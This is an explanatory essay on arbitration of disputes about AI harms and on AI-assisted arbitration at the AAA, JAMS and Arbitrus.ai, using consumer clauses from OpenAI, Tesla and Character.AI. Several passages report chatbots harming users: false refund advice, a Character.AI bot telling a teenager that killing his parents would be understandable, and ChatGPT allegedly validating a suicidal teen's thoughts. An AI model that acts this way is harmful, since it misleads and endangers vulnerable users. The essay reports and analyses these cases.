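# Can AI-run arbitration resolve disputes about AI harms in ways both sides accept as legitimate?

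## What is arbitration, and what would it mean for an AI to run it?

Arbitration is a private way to decide a dispute. Under the parties' contract, a neutral arbitrator hears both sides and issues a decision, called an award, that a court can enforce. Its legal basis in the United States is the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) of 1925. The law professor Imre Szalai traced the act to merchant organisations that wanted a quick way to settle disputes between businesses (cited in Evans 2026, *The Silicon Arbiter*). The act now also covers the terms people accept when they open an account with a shop, a bank or a chatbot company. Those terms often contain a pre-dispute clause, in which both sides agree, before any dispute exists, to use arbitration.

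When an AI system gives false advice or buys the wrong thing, an arbitrator may decide who pays, instead of a judge. Arbitration bodies have also begun to use AI in handling cases, so in a single dispute AI can both cause the loss and help decide who bears it.

### One claim, from clause to award

In an invented case, Dana asks a shop's chatbot how long she would have to return a $1,900 laptop, and it answers 45 days. The shop's real limit is 14 days, so it refuses when she tries to send the laptop back in the fourth week. Dana had ticked a box accepting the shop's terms, one of which sends disputes to the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit arbitration provider, which is an organisation that supplies rules, staff and arbitrators. She could not have bargained over that term. The AAA's *Consumer Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* (2025) includes non-negotiable terms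 in its definition of a consumer agreement.

The AAA checks such clauses against its Consumer Due Process Protocol, a set of minimum fairness standards, and can refuse to handle claims under a clause that doesn't meet them. Dana could also avoid arbitration, because either side may take its own claim to small claims court if the amount is within that court's limit, and $1,900 is.

Suppose Dana stays with arbitration. She files a written demand that describes the dispute and the amount she is claiming, along with a copy of the agreement and a fee. The shop has 14 days to answer. If it doesn't, the AAA treats its silence as a denial and the case goes on. Dana still has to prove her claim, because an arbitrator cannot make an award based only on the other side's absence.

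The contract names no arbitrator, so the AAA appoints one from its roster. The arbitrator must disclose any tie to either side that could raise doubts about their impartiality. If Dana objects to the appointment, the AAA's decision on the objection is final.

Next, the two sides exchange the documents they mean to rely on. This may be the most important stage in a claim about an AI system. Dana has a screenshot, if she thought to take one. The shop, or the company that supplies its chatbot, has the full log, the instructions the chatbot ran on and any record of other customers who got the same wrong answer. The arbitrator can order a party to hand over relevant documents that the other side cannot readily get, so the evidence Dana obtains depends largely on whether she knows what to ask for and whether the arbitrator thinks her request is proportionate to a dispute over a laptop.

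She will probably never speak to the arbitrator about the merits. Where no claim exceeds $25,000, the arbitrator decides on documents alone unless both sides agree to a hearing or the arbitrator finds one necessary. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *AAA Unveils Significant Revisions to Consumer Arbitration Rules* (2025), either party could get a hearing by asking for one before May 2025, and the AAA considered raising the $25,000 threshold to $50,000 but decided against it. Hearings are normally held by video call. Each side presents its case and questions the other's witnesses, and the arbitrator need not follow the legal rules of evidence.

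The arbitrator must issue a signed, written award with a brief explanation within 14 days of the close of a documents-only case, or within 30 days after a hearing. The award can grant anything a court could have granted. Either side then has 20 days to ask the arbitrator to correct clerical or arithmetic errors, but the arbitrator cannot reconsider the merits. If Dana wins and the shop does not pay, she can ask a court to enter judgment on the award and then collect as she would on any other judgment.

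The shop pays most of the fees. Under the American Arbitration Association's *Consumer Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures Administrative Fee Schedule* (2026), Dana pays at most $225. The shop pays $375 on filing, $1,400 for case management and $300 for each hour of the arbitrator's time. If the arbitrator spent four hours reading and writing, the shop would owe $2,975, about $1,000 more than the price of the laptop, and it generally cannot recover that from her even if it wins.

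Court files are mostly open, but in arbitration the AAA and the arbitrator must keep the case confidential. The AAA may publish awards with the names removed, and the duty does not in itself stop Dana from talking. Still, the next customer the chatbot misleads will have trouble finding out that Dana won, or why. Arbitration also has no jury. Consumer clauses usually rule out class actions too, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with the same complaint, so a thousand misled customers would each have to file a separate claim, and more often none of them do.

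Under the AAA's rules, Dana can appeal only if the arbitration clause provides for it. A court can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, explains in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that courts generally cannot review the arbitrator's reasoning. So if the arbitrator misreads the chat log, that reading will in practice stand.

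### The steps of automation

The phrase "AI arbitrator" can refer to an AI that does a little of this work or much of it, so it helps to distinguish four steps.

1. **AI summarises.** Software sorts the documents, extracts the claims and builds a timeline, and a human arbitrator does the rest. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, puts this at the most limited end of its own spectrum of uses.
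2. **AI drafts and a human signs.** The software also analyses the issues and writes a proposed award, which a human arbitrator edits and issues. The AAA's AI Arbitrator works this way, for two-party commercial and construction cases on documents alone, if both sides opt in.
3. **AI decides and a human can rehear.** The machine's decision stands unless a party asks for a human to take the case afresh.
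4. **AI decides finally.** No human arbitrator looks at the merits before or after.

Summarising tools, AI drafting under a human signature and final decisions by AI are all available today, while AI decisions with a right to a human rehearing seem so far to be only an idea. The first two are AI-assisted arbitration, and the last two are AI-run arbitration. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) also has a forecasting tool, the Resolution Simulator, which is neither because it gives one party a simulated decision that binds nobody. *Introducing the AAA AI Arbitrator* distinguishes this tool from the AI arbitrator.

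Dana's case could not currently go to the AI Arbitrator, which does not take consumer disputes, though the AAA expects to extend it to them. Small consumer claims would fit it closely because the 2025 rules already made them documents-only cases, the format the tool uses.

The product furthest along is Arbitrus.ai, which a start-up called Fortuna Arbitration launched in February 2025. Its founders say it can fully replace human arbitrators, according to LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge* (2025). Its listing on Legaltech Hub, a directory of legal software, says that both sides upload evidence and briefs, with a hearing if necessary, and the system then issues a binding decision in as little as seven days. The pricing seems better suited to larger disputes than to small consumer claims. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) advertise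 a fall in cost from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. For cases under $75,000, they suggest charging roughly half of a human arbitrator's $10,500, which is still more than twice what Dana paid for the laptop.

A former judge, commenting on the website of ACR-GNY (2025), a New York association of dispute-resolution professionals, suggested allowing an appeal from the AI to a live arbitrator. The appellant would pay all the costs if the result came out substantially the same. This could discourage frivolous appeals, but at the AAA's hourly rate, three hours of rehearing would put $900 of Dana's money at risk over a $1,900 claim. A right to a human on those terms would be worth much more to the shop than to her. Whether the third step differs much from the fourth depends on details such as who pays for the rehearing.

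The second step can also be hard to distinguish from the fourth. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that automation bias, the tendency of people checking a machine's recommendation to accept it even when it is wrong, could gradually lead arbitrators to approve drafts instead of deciding cases. An arbitrator who signs whatever the software produces is formally at step two but in practice at step four, and neither party could tell from the award.

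According to Evans, a human signature adds accountability because a named person takes responsibility, and others can examine that person's reasoning and call them to account for misconduct. This argument has some merit, but accountability is limited in consumer arbitration. Under the AAA's rules, the parties agree in advance that they cannot sue the arbitrator for any act or omission in the case or call the arbitrator as a witness. The remaining checks are the duty to disclose conflicts, the possibility of disqualification during the case, and the arbitrator's own reputation and conscience, though software has no obvious equivalent to reputation and conscience.

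### What counts as an AI harm

Here, an AI harm means a loss or injury that an AI system's behaviour helped to cause. Some cases suit arbitration much better than others.

Dana's dispute is the simplest kind, in which someone loses money because of a chatbot's false statement. The sum is small and definite, and the evidence is a short text. A second kind involves AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. For example, a user tells an agent to book one refundable ticket, and it buys four nonrefundable ones. The sum is again definite, but it is much less clear who should pay it. The user gave the instruction, one company built the agent, another may have supplied the underlying model, and the airline only sold what a customer appeared to order. The user's arbitration clause may cover only one of these companies.

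Discriminatory screening is harder to arbitrate. Software that ranks job applicants or prospective tenants may turn down members of one group more often than others with the same qualifications. A rejected applicant cannot see this in their own file, because it shows up only when many applicants are compared. A confidential process that takes one claim at a time, with limited exchange of documents, is poorly suited to detecting it.

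Psychological injury raises different problems. A person might talk to a companion chatbot every day for months and become seriously ill. The record may include thousands of intimate messages, the cause is open to dispute, and there is no price to determine the damages. It would be odd to decide such a claim on documents alone, and any substantial claim would exceed the $25,000 limit anyway.

Finally, AI systems can hurt people who never used them, such as a person falsely accused in a chatbot's answer or a woman whose face someone puts into a fake video. These people never accepted any terms, so no arbitration clause binds them. Both sides could still agree to arbitrate after the dispute arises, as the AAA's rules allow, but the injured person would have to want it.

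### Three meanings of legitimacy

An AI's award could be legitimate in at least three senses. The first is legal validity, which means a court will treat the decision as an award and enforce it. The second is fairness by an outside standard, as judged by someone with no stake in the case who looks at how the arbitrator reached the decision and whether it fits the facts and the law. The third is acceptance by the parties, above all by the loser. Acceptance rests on perceived legitimacy, the belief that the arbitrator was entitled to decide and that one ought to follow the result. This is more than compliance, since a party who loses and drops the matter because she has no appeal may still think the process was rigged.

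People often conflate fairness with acceptance. Gorer writes that arbitration's legitimacy depends on people perceiving its decisions as fair, careful and independent, but people can mistake a fair decision for an unfair one, or the reverse. The American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution* explains that its system restates each party's case and asks whether it has understood correctly because research shows that people accept outcomes more readily when they feel heard. That is a good reason to ask, but it is also a way to raise acceptance without making the decision more accurate.

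Suppose the arbitrator in Dana's case rules for the shop because the written terms she accepted override anything the chatbot told her. The award is signed, briefly explained and on time, so a court would enforce it. Many outsiders would call it unfair, since the shop put the chatbot there to answer this kind of question. Dana might still accept it, because she got to tell her story and received a courteous reply. Or the arbitrator might rule against her for a good reason, such as that the full log includes a correction from the chatbot two messages later, and she might reject the award because she thinks the shop doctored the log.

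Parties can also accept a decision that isn't valid as an arbitration award. Evans imagines parties who agree to settle a dispute by flipping a coin or consulting an oracle. Their contract would bind them, and both might be content with the result, but in his view no court could confirm it as an award under the FAA. He puts a decision made entirely by AI in the same category. Other scholars, including Szalai, read the act more permissively. In Canada, a ruling discussed in Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* has already invalidated one award because of over-reliance on AI. A court can set an award aside because of how the arbitrator reached it, even if the result was right.

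In LaPaglia v. Valve, the best-known American dispute so far, an award survived a challenge but the other two questions remained open. The losing party, who had brought a claim against the video-game company Valve, accused the AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case and of combining claims without consent. Bloomberg Government reports that a federal court in California dismissed the challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, because the case raised no question of federal law and the sum fell short of the $75,000 that would have let the court hear it on other grounds. Dana's $1,900 would also fall short. The loser did not accept the award, and the court did not rule on what the arbitrator had done with ChatGPT.

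## Where do disputes about AI harms go now?

Dana's contract was with a shop that used a chatbot, but when the AI system is the product, the customer's contract is with the company that sells it. If that contract has an arbitration clause, the clause determines where a claim goes. The arbitration clause in the consumer terms of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, affects both what a claim is worth and who could decide it.

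### OpenAI's clause

People who use ChatGPT accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which require them to arbitrate any claim related to the service, even one that arose before the terms existed. Residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms. Users can opt out through an online form within 30 days of opening an account, but most people who end up with a dispute will have it after that deadline. Users also have 30 days to opt out of any change to the arbitration terms, but they stay bound by the version they accepted before.

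A user with a complaint must first send OpenAI a notice, and the two sides then have 60 days to settle. Either can ask for a settlement conference, and the legal deadline for bringing a claim is paused during this stage. The online form for this stage, *Informal Dispute Resolutions*, includes a reminder that users may opt out of arbitration, but it comes too late for most of them.

If the talks fail, the case goes to National Arbitration and Mediation (NAM), an arbitration provider. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists the American Arbitration Association instead, so this is worth checking on OpenAI's own page. A single arbitrator hears the case, by video if possible. OpenAI promises not to seek its legal fees from the user unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous. Users can still take individual claims to small claims court.

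OpenAI's arbitration clause requires the arbitrator to be a retired judge or a lawyer licensed in California. An AI system can be neither, so the clause excludes AI-run arbitration, but it would still allow a retired judge to sign a draft that software wrote. OpenAI could also drop the requirement, but users who noticed the change could opt out and keep their human arbitrator.

Users give up class actions and jury trials. An arbitrator can grant relief only to the individual, and a user who wants a court to order a change to the product for everyone must finish arbitration first. When 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, NAM groups them into batches of up to 50. Each batch has one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees, which makes handling many claims much cheaper for the company.

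OpenAI also limits its total liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone paying $20 a month, that is $240. The cap applies only as far as the law allows, so it might not apply to a claim for serious injury, but it is unclear whether an arbitrator or a court would decide that. The terms leave most questions to the arbitrator but reserve disputes about "enforceability" for the courts of San Francisco, and that could mean the enforceability of the whole agreement or only of the class-action waiver.

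All of this depends on the user having accepted the terms, which a class action filed on 5 May 2026 may test. The plaintiff alleges that OpenAI let third parties collect what people typed into ChatGPT, and seeks damages that could reach $5,000 per violation. *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, an analysis of the case by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, identifies the weak point as a line on ChatGPT's homepage telling users that they agree to the terms by sending a message. A user could submit a question without seeing that line, and California courts are reluctant to enforce terms on so little notice. If the terms hold, possibly millions of people would each have to bring a separate, confidential claim.

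Tesla, whose cars come with driver-assistance software, has a similar clause. In the wording reprinted by Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, a buyer writes to the company, waits 60 days, and then goes to a single arbitrator under the AAA. The buyer can opt out within 30 days, but only by sending a letter (Chemello, *Tesla's Safety Lawsuits Never Reach Courts Because Of The Fine Print*, 2026). For chatbots, *Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026) compares 20 standard contracts from 13 providers, including their rules on where disputes go, but only for customers in the UK and Europe.

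### A contract from the age of 15

The best-documented dispute over such a clause concerns Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. In December 2024 two families sued its maker, Character Technologies, in a federal court in Texas, along with the company's founders and Google. One of the mothers told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of A.F* (2025) that her autistic son began using the app in 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. Within months he was having daily panic attacks and harming himself. She found conversations on his phone in which a chatbot had told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. When she testified, he was living in a residential treatment centre.

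The company responded that her son had agreed to arbitrate. According to A.F., it relied on a contract he had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. She said the company made clear that the family would face years of appeals if they refused to arbitrate. She testified that when they filed for arbitration to have the contract voided, the company would not take part. This is one side's account, given during a lawsuit.

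In April 2025 Judge Roy Payne granted requests by Character Technologies, its founders and Google to send a family's chatbot safety claims to arbitration. MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025) notes that the order was brief and referred only to reasons the judge had given orally. It therefore offers other families little guidance on why a teenager's acceptance of the terms should count.

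On 1 October 2025, one of the two families told the court that it had won a partial award, according to Mealey's *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025). The arbitrator had found that the child's claims fell outside the arbitration clause. Three weeks later the court lifted its stay on those claims, as Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reports. The arbitrator's ruling is some evidence of fairness, because an arbitrator has work only if the clause applies. But more than ten months after the families sued, the only question decided was who should hear one child's case.

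Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide, sued the same defendants, and her case did produce a public ruling. At an early stage, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. If she had, the First Amendment could have barred most of the claims. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her suit and others, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The legal scholar Calvert writes in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (2026) that the settlements leave basic questions open, including whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

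Courts have since disagreed about how far arbitration clauses bind children. The cases involve games, but their reasoning could apply to chatbots. Minors can normally cancel, or "disaffirm", their contracts. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* describes a December 2025 ruling by a federal court in California on a child who had disaffirmed all her contracts with a game company. The contract had a delegation clause, which lets the arbitrator decide whether the agreement to arbitrate is valid. The court held that she would have had to disaffirm that clause specifically, which is a lot to expect of a child. Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *Epic Games Wins Renewed Bid to Arbitrate Kid's Privacy Claims* (2025) reported that another California judge had held a child under 13 to a game's arbitration clause because she had opened the account herself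 and played regularly.

In October 2025, by contrast, a California state judge ruled that federal law made the gaming platform Roblox's arbitration clause unenforceable in a suit over child sexual exploitation (The Capitol Forum, *Roblox*, 2025). A.F. also alleges that chatbots sexually exploited her son, so families like hers might be able to make a similar argument, though a court would have to decide whether it works when no human adult sent the messages.

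### An award over software that did not work

Few arbitrations over AI products become public. One public case concerns Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" package, which Tesla has sold for $8,000 to $15,000 and which still requires a driver to supervise it. The OECD's *Tesla Faces Consumer Backlash Over Unfulfilled Full Self-Driving AI Promises* (2025) treats the refund disputes over this software as an AI incident.

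Marc Dobin, a Tesla owner in Washington, paid $10,000 for the Full Self-Driving package, hoping it would help his wife stay independent as her motor skills declined. Electrek's *Tesla was forced to reimburse Full Self-Driving in arbitration* reports that Tesla would not switch the software on until he reached a certain "safety score", a condition that was not in the contract. He got a video hearing almost a year after filing his claim. Tesla's only witness was a technician who had not reviewed the car's driving logs and did not know what equipment it had. The arbitrator ruled on 30 June 2025 that the feature had not been functional or available, and ordered Tesla to pay $10,600 plus $7,975 in arbitration fees. The Deep Dive (2026) reports that Tesla has paid.

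So a customer can win against a large company over an AI product, and the company can comply with the award. But Dobin is a lawyer with years of experience in arbitration, and he did the work himself for free. An owner who had to hire a similar lawyer could easily have spent more than the award. His argument was also unusually simple. As he explained in a comment on the article, the award rested on the missing safety-score condition, so the arbitrator never had to decide how well the software drives. The award also doesn't bind the arbitrator in the next owner's case.

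Tesla owners who tried to sue together have done worse. Judge Gilliam, a federal judge, sent four owners' claims about self-driving to arbitration and dismissed the claims of a fifth, who had signed no arbitration agreement but had waited too long to sue. In August 2025, a federal judge let another group, who had opted out of arbitration, proceed as a class. But in October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, broke up the class because nothing proved that all its members had seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. People misled by chatbots might face the same problem, since each of them sees a different conversation. Many might have to sue alone even if they never agreed to arbitration.

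### Which harms a clause can reach

Arbitration clauses can cover discrimination claims as well as small money losses like Dana's and Dobin's, provided the person harmed signed an agreement. Under OpenAI's *Applicant Arbitration Agreement*, job applicants must arbitrate claims about how the company selects employees. The arbitrator also decides most disputes about whether the agreement is valid. If an employer with similar terms used AI to rank applicants, a rejected applicant would have to take a bias claim to private arbitration. An applicant who signed no such agreement, or whose complaint is against the separate company that built the software, could usually go to court.

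Arbitration clauses often cover serious injuries that a customer would not expect them to cover. Tesla's clause bars buyers from court even over serious injury or death, according to MATR's *Bought a Tesla?* (2026), and buyers accept it by default in an online order that takes about ten taps. Few are likely to be thinking about a fatal crash at that point. Their consent is probably legally valid, but it is a weak reason to regard the arbitrator's decision as fair.

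People who never signed an arbitration agreement keep their right to sue. *Tesla's Direct Sales Model Helps It Thwart Customer Lawsuits* (2022) notes that shareholders and victims of accidents involving other people's cars have sued Tesla. Dillon Angulo was standing beside a parked truck on a Florida road when a Tesla hit him and killed the woman he was with. Kushner's *Paint It Black* uses thousands of pages of court filings and depositions to reconstruct the long legal fight that followed. A jury found Tesla partly liable and ordered it to pay more than $200 million, according to Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025).

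Claims from the same crash can therefore go to different places. In 2026 a Tesla Model Y turning left killed a teacher and mother of five. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) reports that, by Tesla's own data, the car's driver-assistance system was engaged. Her family can ask for a jury. If the crash had also badly injured the car's owner, and the owner had not sent the opt-out letter in time, the owner's claim would go to a private arbitrator. The family and the owner would be arguing about the same software in the same few seconds, and they could get opposite answers.

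### Why these claims are hard to prove

The company usually has the best evidence. In the Model Y crash, Tesla holds the video. AOinform's *Иски против Tesla не доходят до суда из-за одного пункта в договоре* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Chemello's article, reports that Tesla cites trade secrets in refusing to share detailed telemetry with owners who say their cars accelerated while they were braking. It also describes an arbitration in which Tesla did not have to hand over material it considered confidential. Going to court doesn't automatically solve this. According to Techdirt, Tesla also tried to keep crash data from the court in the case it lost before the jury. But a judge can order disclosure in public, and lawyers in later cases can learn from that order what to ask for.

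Chatbot users are in a somewhat better position because they can often read the conversation. A.F. found the messages on her son's phone, but she could not learn from it whether the company had tested for such messages, what any tests showed, or how many other children had received similar ones. Her claims of defective design depend on that information.

AI systems also change. Tesla updates its cars' software remotely, and OpenAI warns users that machine learning is probabilistic. A claimant who types the same question into a chatbot a year later may therefore get a different answer from a different model, which proves little about the original answer. Unless the company has kept the old version and lets someone test it, the arbitrator has to rely on records the company made.

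Resolving a dispute about an AI harm also requires establishing what caused it. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her family's home in Texas. US safety investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The fact that a Tesla with driver assistance hit a house would, on its own, have suggested that Autopilot was the cause.

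Claims of psychological harm are even harder to decide. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that ChatGPT validated his most harmful thoughts and worked to separate him from his family. OpenAI's answer, as Calvert summarises it, cites problems Adam already had and more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT directed him to seek help. Both accounts could accurately describe parts of a long record. Deciding between them takes expert evidence about Adam's mind, and probably about how ChatGPT affects other users.

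### JAMS's rules for AI disputes

The arbitration provider JAMS has rules for disputes about AI. They apply when the parties choose them, or by default when a dispute about AI comes to JAMS and no other rules are prescribed (JAMS, 2024). They differ from its ordinary rules mainly in how experts inspect AI systems, how fast the case moves and how much stays confidential, according to Wolters Kluwer's *JAMS Publishes Artificial Intelligence Arbitration Rules, but Are They Fit for Purpose?*.

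If the parties cannot agree on an arbitrator, JAMS sends them a list of at least five people it has approved for technical disputes. Each side strikes two names and ranks the rest. Choosing from this list seems better than picking a general commercial arbitrator, because someone who understands how a model works is less likely to be impressed by a confident but empty explanation from either party.

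The rule on inspection has more mixed effects. A company doesn't have to hand over its models, software or training data. Instead, it makes them available to one or more experts in a secure environment that it sets up, and the experts may not remove anything. Companies have good reason to want this, since a leaked model could be worth far more than the claim. But the claimant then needs an expert, who has to work in the company's environment with whatever the company has installed there. If both sides ask, the arbitrator can appoint a neutral expert, whose cost they split equally unless the arbitrator divides it differently. Half of an AI expert's fee would be far out of proportion to a claim like Dana's.

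Other limits are harder on the side that lacks the documents. Each side can normally question one witness under oath before the hearing. Document requests must be narrow, and a party need not search its backups or produce most metadata unless the other side shows a compelling need. In an AI case, those backups or metadata could contain the record of which version of a model was running. The arbitrator can relax all of these limits, so their effect depends a good deal on who the arbitrator is.

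In return, the case moves quickly. The arbitrator sets a deadline, no more than 75 days after the first conference, for gathering ordinary evidence. The hearing starts within 60 days of that deadline, and the award follows within 30 days of the hearing's close. The rules' creators argue on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by lawyers, that tailored rules can produce fairer results faster and more cheaply. They have an interest in saying so, and their claim about fairness is much harder to check than their claim about speed.

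These JAMS rules cover disputes about AI but not the use of AI to decide them, as JAMS's *Dispute Resolution in the AI Age* acknowledges. The arbitrator must sign the award and normally must also give brief reasons.

### Privacy against precedent

JAMS's ordinary rules require only JAMS and the arbitrator to keep a case confidential. Its AI rules also require the parties and their lawyers to keep all details of the arbitration and the award confidential, unless the law requires disclosure or a party goes to court over the award. Dobin's case was under the AAA, which imposes no such duty on the parties. Under JAMS's AI rules, he could not have written the blog post through which other owners learned of his win, and a parent in A.F.'s position could not freely tell senators that the company had refused to take part.

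There is still a serious case for confidentiality. The evidence in a chatbot claim may be a teenager's most private messages, and A.F. sued under initials to protect her son. She testified that during the litigation the company made him sit for questioning while he was in a mental health institution. A private process could in principle spare a family some of that. It also lets a company open its systems to an expert without showing them to competitors, which might make it more willing to do so. Going to court doesn't guarantee a public answer either, as the Garcia settlement shows.

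Confidentiality stops each case from informing the next. AOinform reports that Tesla has quietly resolved 920 consumer claims over ten years, twice as many as nine other leading carmakers in the US combined. The comparison is rough, partly because Tesla sells directly to customers while its rivals sell through dealers. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the 920 claims are unrelated complaints or a few recurring defects. In a letter to Elon Musk, Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) objected that forced arbitration shields the company from public scrutiny in this way.

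Secrecy probably does more harm with AI than with most products. Many users share the same model, so a fault that hurts one of them may be hurting thousands of others at the same time. Public bodies can find some patterns without private lawsuits, and the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. But A.F. said she was only the second person in the country to sue an AI company over this kind of harm to a child, and that Garcia's public case gave her the courage to do it.

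## How do today's AI arbitrators work?

OpenAI's clause requires a human arbitrator, and JAMS's rules for AI disputes also leave the decision to a human. At the AAA, however, an AI Arbitrator drafts the award and a human signs it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), this was the first time a major arbitration body had used AI to generate awards. The tool doesn't take consumer claims yet, but it is probably the best guide to how a provider would automate them.

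### From filing to signature

In another invented case, a tiling firm says a building contractor owes it $30,000 for finished work, and the contractor replies that the tiles are coming loose. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the tiler files online with a short account of the dispute, the sum it wants and a copy of the contract. It pays $2,500, which covers both the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The contractor then has 10 business days to agree to the AI process. If it refuses, the tiler gets the $2,500 back, and the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration if the contract calls for it.

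Both sides agree to have the AI Arbitrator make a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and issues. The tiler then sends in its argument and evidence, the contractor answers, and the tiler may reply. If the contractor wants money for repairs, it can pay another $2,500 to file a counterclaim. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator considers anything outside these submissions.

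The software summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources, and the parties check the summaries and can correct them. It then summarises the whole case, with a timeline, each side's position and the main issues. The parties can comment on this too, and their comments go to the human arbitrator, as the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* explains. If the software has overlooked a signed inspection certificate, the tiler can point that out. This seems a good safeguard, because the parties are best placed to notice a missing fact and can do so before anyone decides the case.

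The next step is to choose a human arbitrator. According to Gorer, the AI proposes a conflict checklist, which the parties review. The law firm Dechert reports that the tool checks for conflicts before a specially trained arbitrator joins the case. Under the AAA's rules, the AI selects that arbitrator from the national roster, so it picks the person who will supervise it, and the rules give no criteria for the choice. This would matter if the AI favoured arbitrators who change very little of its work, though there is no sign that it does. However, if either party objects to the arbitrator for bias or lack of diligence, the AAA removes that person, whereas in a consumer case like Dana's the AAA would rule on the objection.

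The AI first summarizes the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, then analyzes each issue for the arbitrator to comment on. It then drafts a proposed award, with brief reasons, any damages and a decision on who pays the costs. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft.

The parties see neither the issue analysis nor the draft award. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) calls the process notably transparent, perhaps more so than ordinary AAA arbitration, which is reasonable as far as the facts go. But if the AI summarised the tiling contract perfectly and then misapplied its clause on late complaints about defects, the parties would first see the mistake in the signed award. By then the arbitrator can fix only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. The human arbitrator therefore has to catch any legal mistake before signing, and the award is due within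 five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

*The AI Arbitrator*, an opinion article published by the American Arbitration Association (AAA), acknowledges that cynics expect arbitrators to rubber-stamp the AI's drafts. It argues that arbitrators will be extra vigilant because they will know they are part of an important experiment. That may well be true of the first fifty cases, but it is a much weaker reason to expect vigilance in the five-thousandth. Data on how often arbitrators change the winner or the amount awarded would be better evidence, and the AAA could collect it because it holds both the drafts and the final awards.

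### What the AAA built it from

The AAA developed the tool with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm. They started with more than 1,500 construction awards, including the arbitrators' reasoning, and refined the system with examples that experts had labelled. Construction lawyers and arbitrators then tested successive versions, according to Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026). A Law360 article (2025) by two partners at Troutman Pepper Locke gives the starting number as about 1,400 cases, all decided on documents alone.

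The AAA says it "trained" the tool on these awards, which could mean several things. The AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* describes carefully engineered prompts, models restricted to defined collections of text, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and supplies them to a language model before it writes. This sounds like a general language model given the AAA's instructions and reference material, possibly with some further training. Either way, its drafts are based on the reasoning human arbitrators wrote in past construction cases. If those arbitrators tended to be too hard on subcontractors with poor paperwork, the drafts could be too.

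Construction was a sensible place to begin because, according to the Law360 article, documents-only construction disputes are usually small, rest on well-developed standard contracts and often cost too much to pursue in the normal way. The article also notes that expansion is harder because few other kinds of dispute have produced a large set of awards made without witnesses. Consumer claims may soon be an exception, now that AAA arbitrators decide most small ones on documents. That should produce such a set over a few years, though few of the awards are likely to be about chatbots.

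The AAA has since opened the tool to commercial cases, but the tool still handles only two-party disputes. That would exclude some of the AI harms described earlier, such as a wrong purchase by an AI agent, which can involve several companies.

The AAA's rules for the AI process also have no stage at which one side can obtain documents from the other. A tiler and a contractor can usually manage without one, since each has the contract, the invoices and the emails. Dana could not, because the shop holds the full chat log. She could ask for it, since the rules let the AAA or the human arbitrator decide matters the rules don't cover, but the decision would be at their discretion. A consumer version of the tool would need a disclosure step to handle most claims about AI systems.

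### How much faster and cheaper it is

The AAA says cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. According to Quinn Emanuel, the comparison is with traditional documents-only arbitration, so these figures don't include the much larger savings from skipping a full hearing. Akin reports that the AAA projects a typical low-value case will take 30 to 45 days, instead of the usual 60 to 75.

These two claims about speed don't match. A 20–25% saving on 60 to 75 days would leave roughly 45 to 60 days, while reaching 30 to 45 days would require a 40–50% saving. The mismatch is probably because the percentages come from trials and the day counts are a forecast for live cases.

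The deadlines in the AAA's rules allow another check.

| Stage | Who acts | Business days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agree to the AI process and respond | Respondent | 10 |
| Main submission | Claimant | 10 |
| Main submission | Respondent | 10 |
| Reply | Claimant | 10 |
| Comments on the AI's summaries | Both parties | Not fixed in the rules |
| Draft, review and signed award | AI and human arbitrator | 5 |

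If everyone uses all the time allowed, the case takes 45 business days plus the comment stage. That is at least 63 calendar days, which is within the AAA's range for an ordinary documents-only case. A counterclaim can add two weeks, and either side can ask for an extra week at each submission. Parties can file early, and a tiler who wants to be paid probably will. But the parties and their lawyers have 40 of the 45 business days, and faster drafting by the AI doesn't shorten those. An award within 30 days would depend mainly on the contractor also filing early, and a contractor that might owe $30,000 may have little reason to do so.

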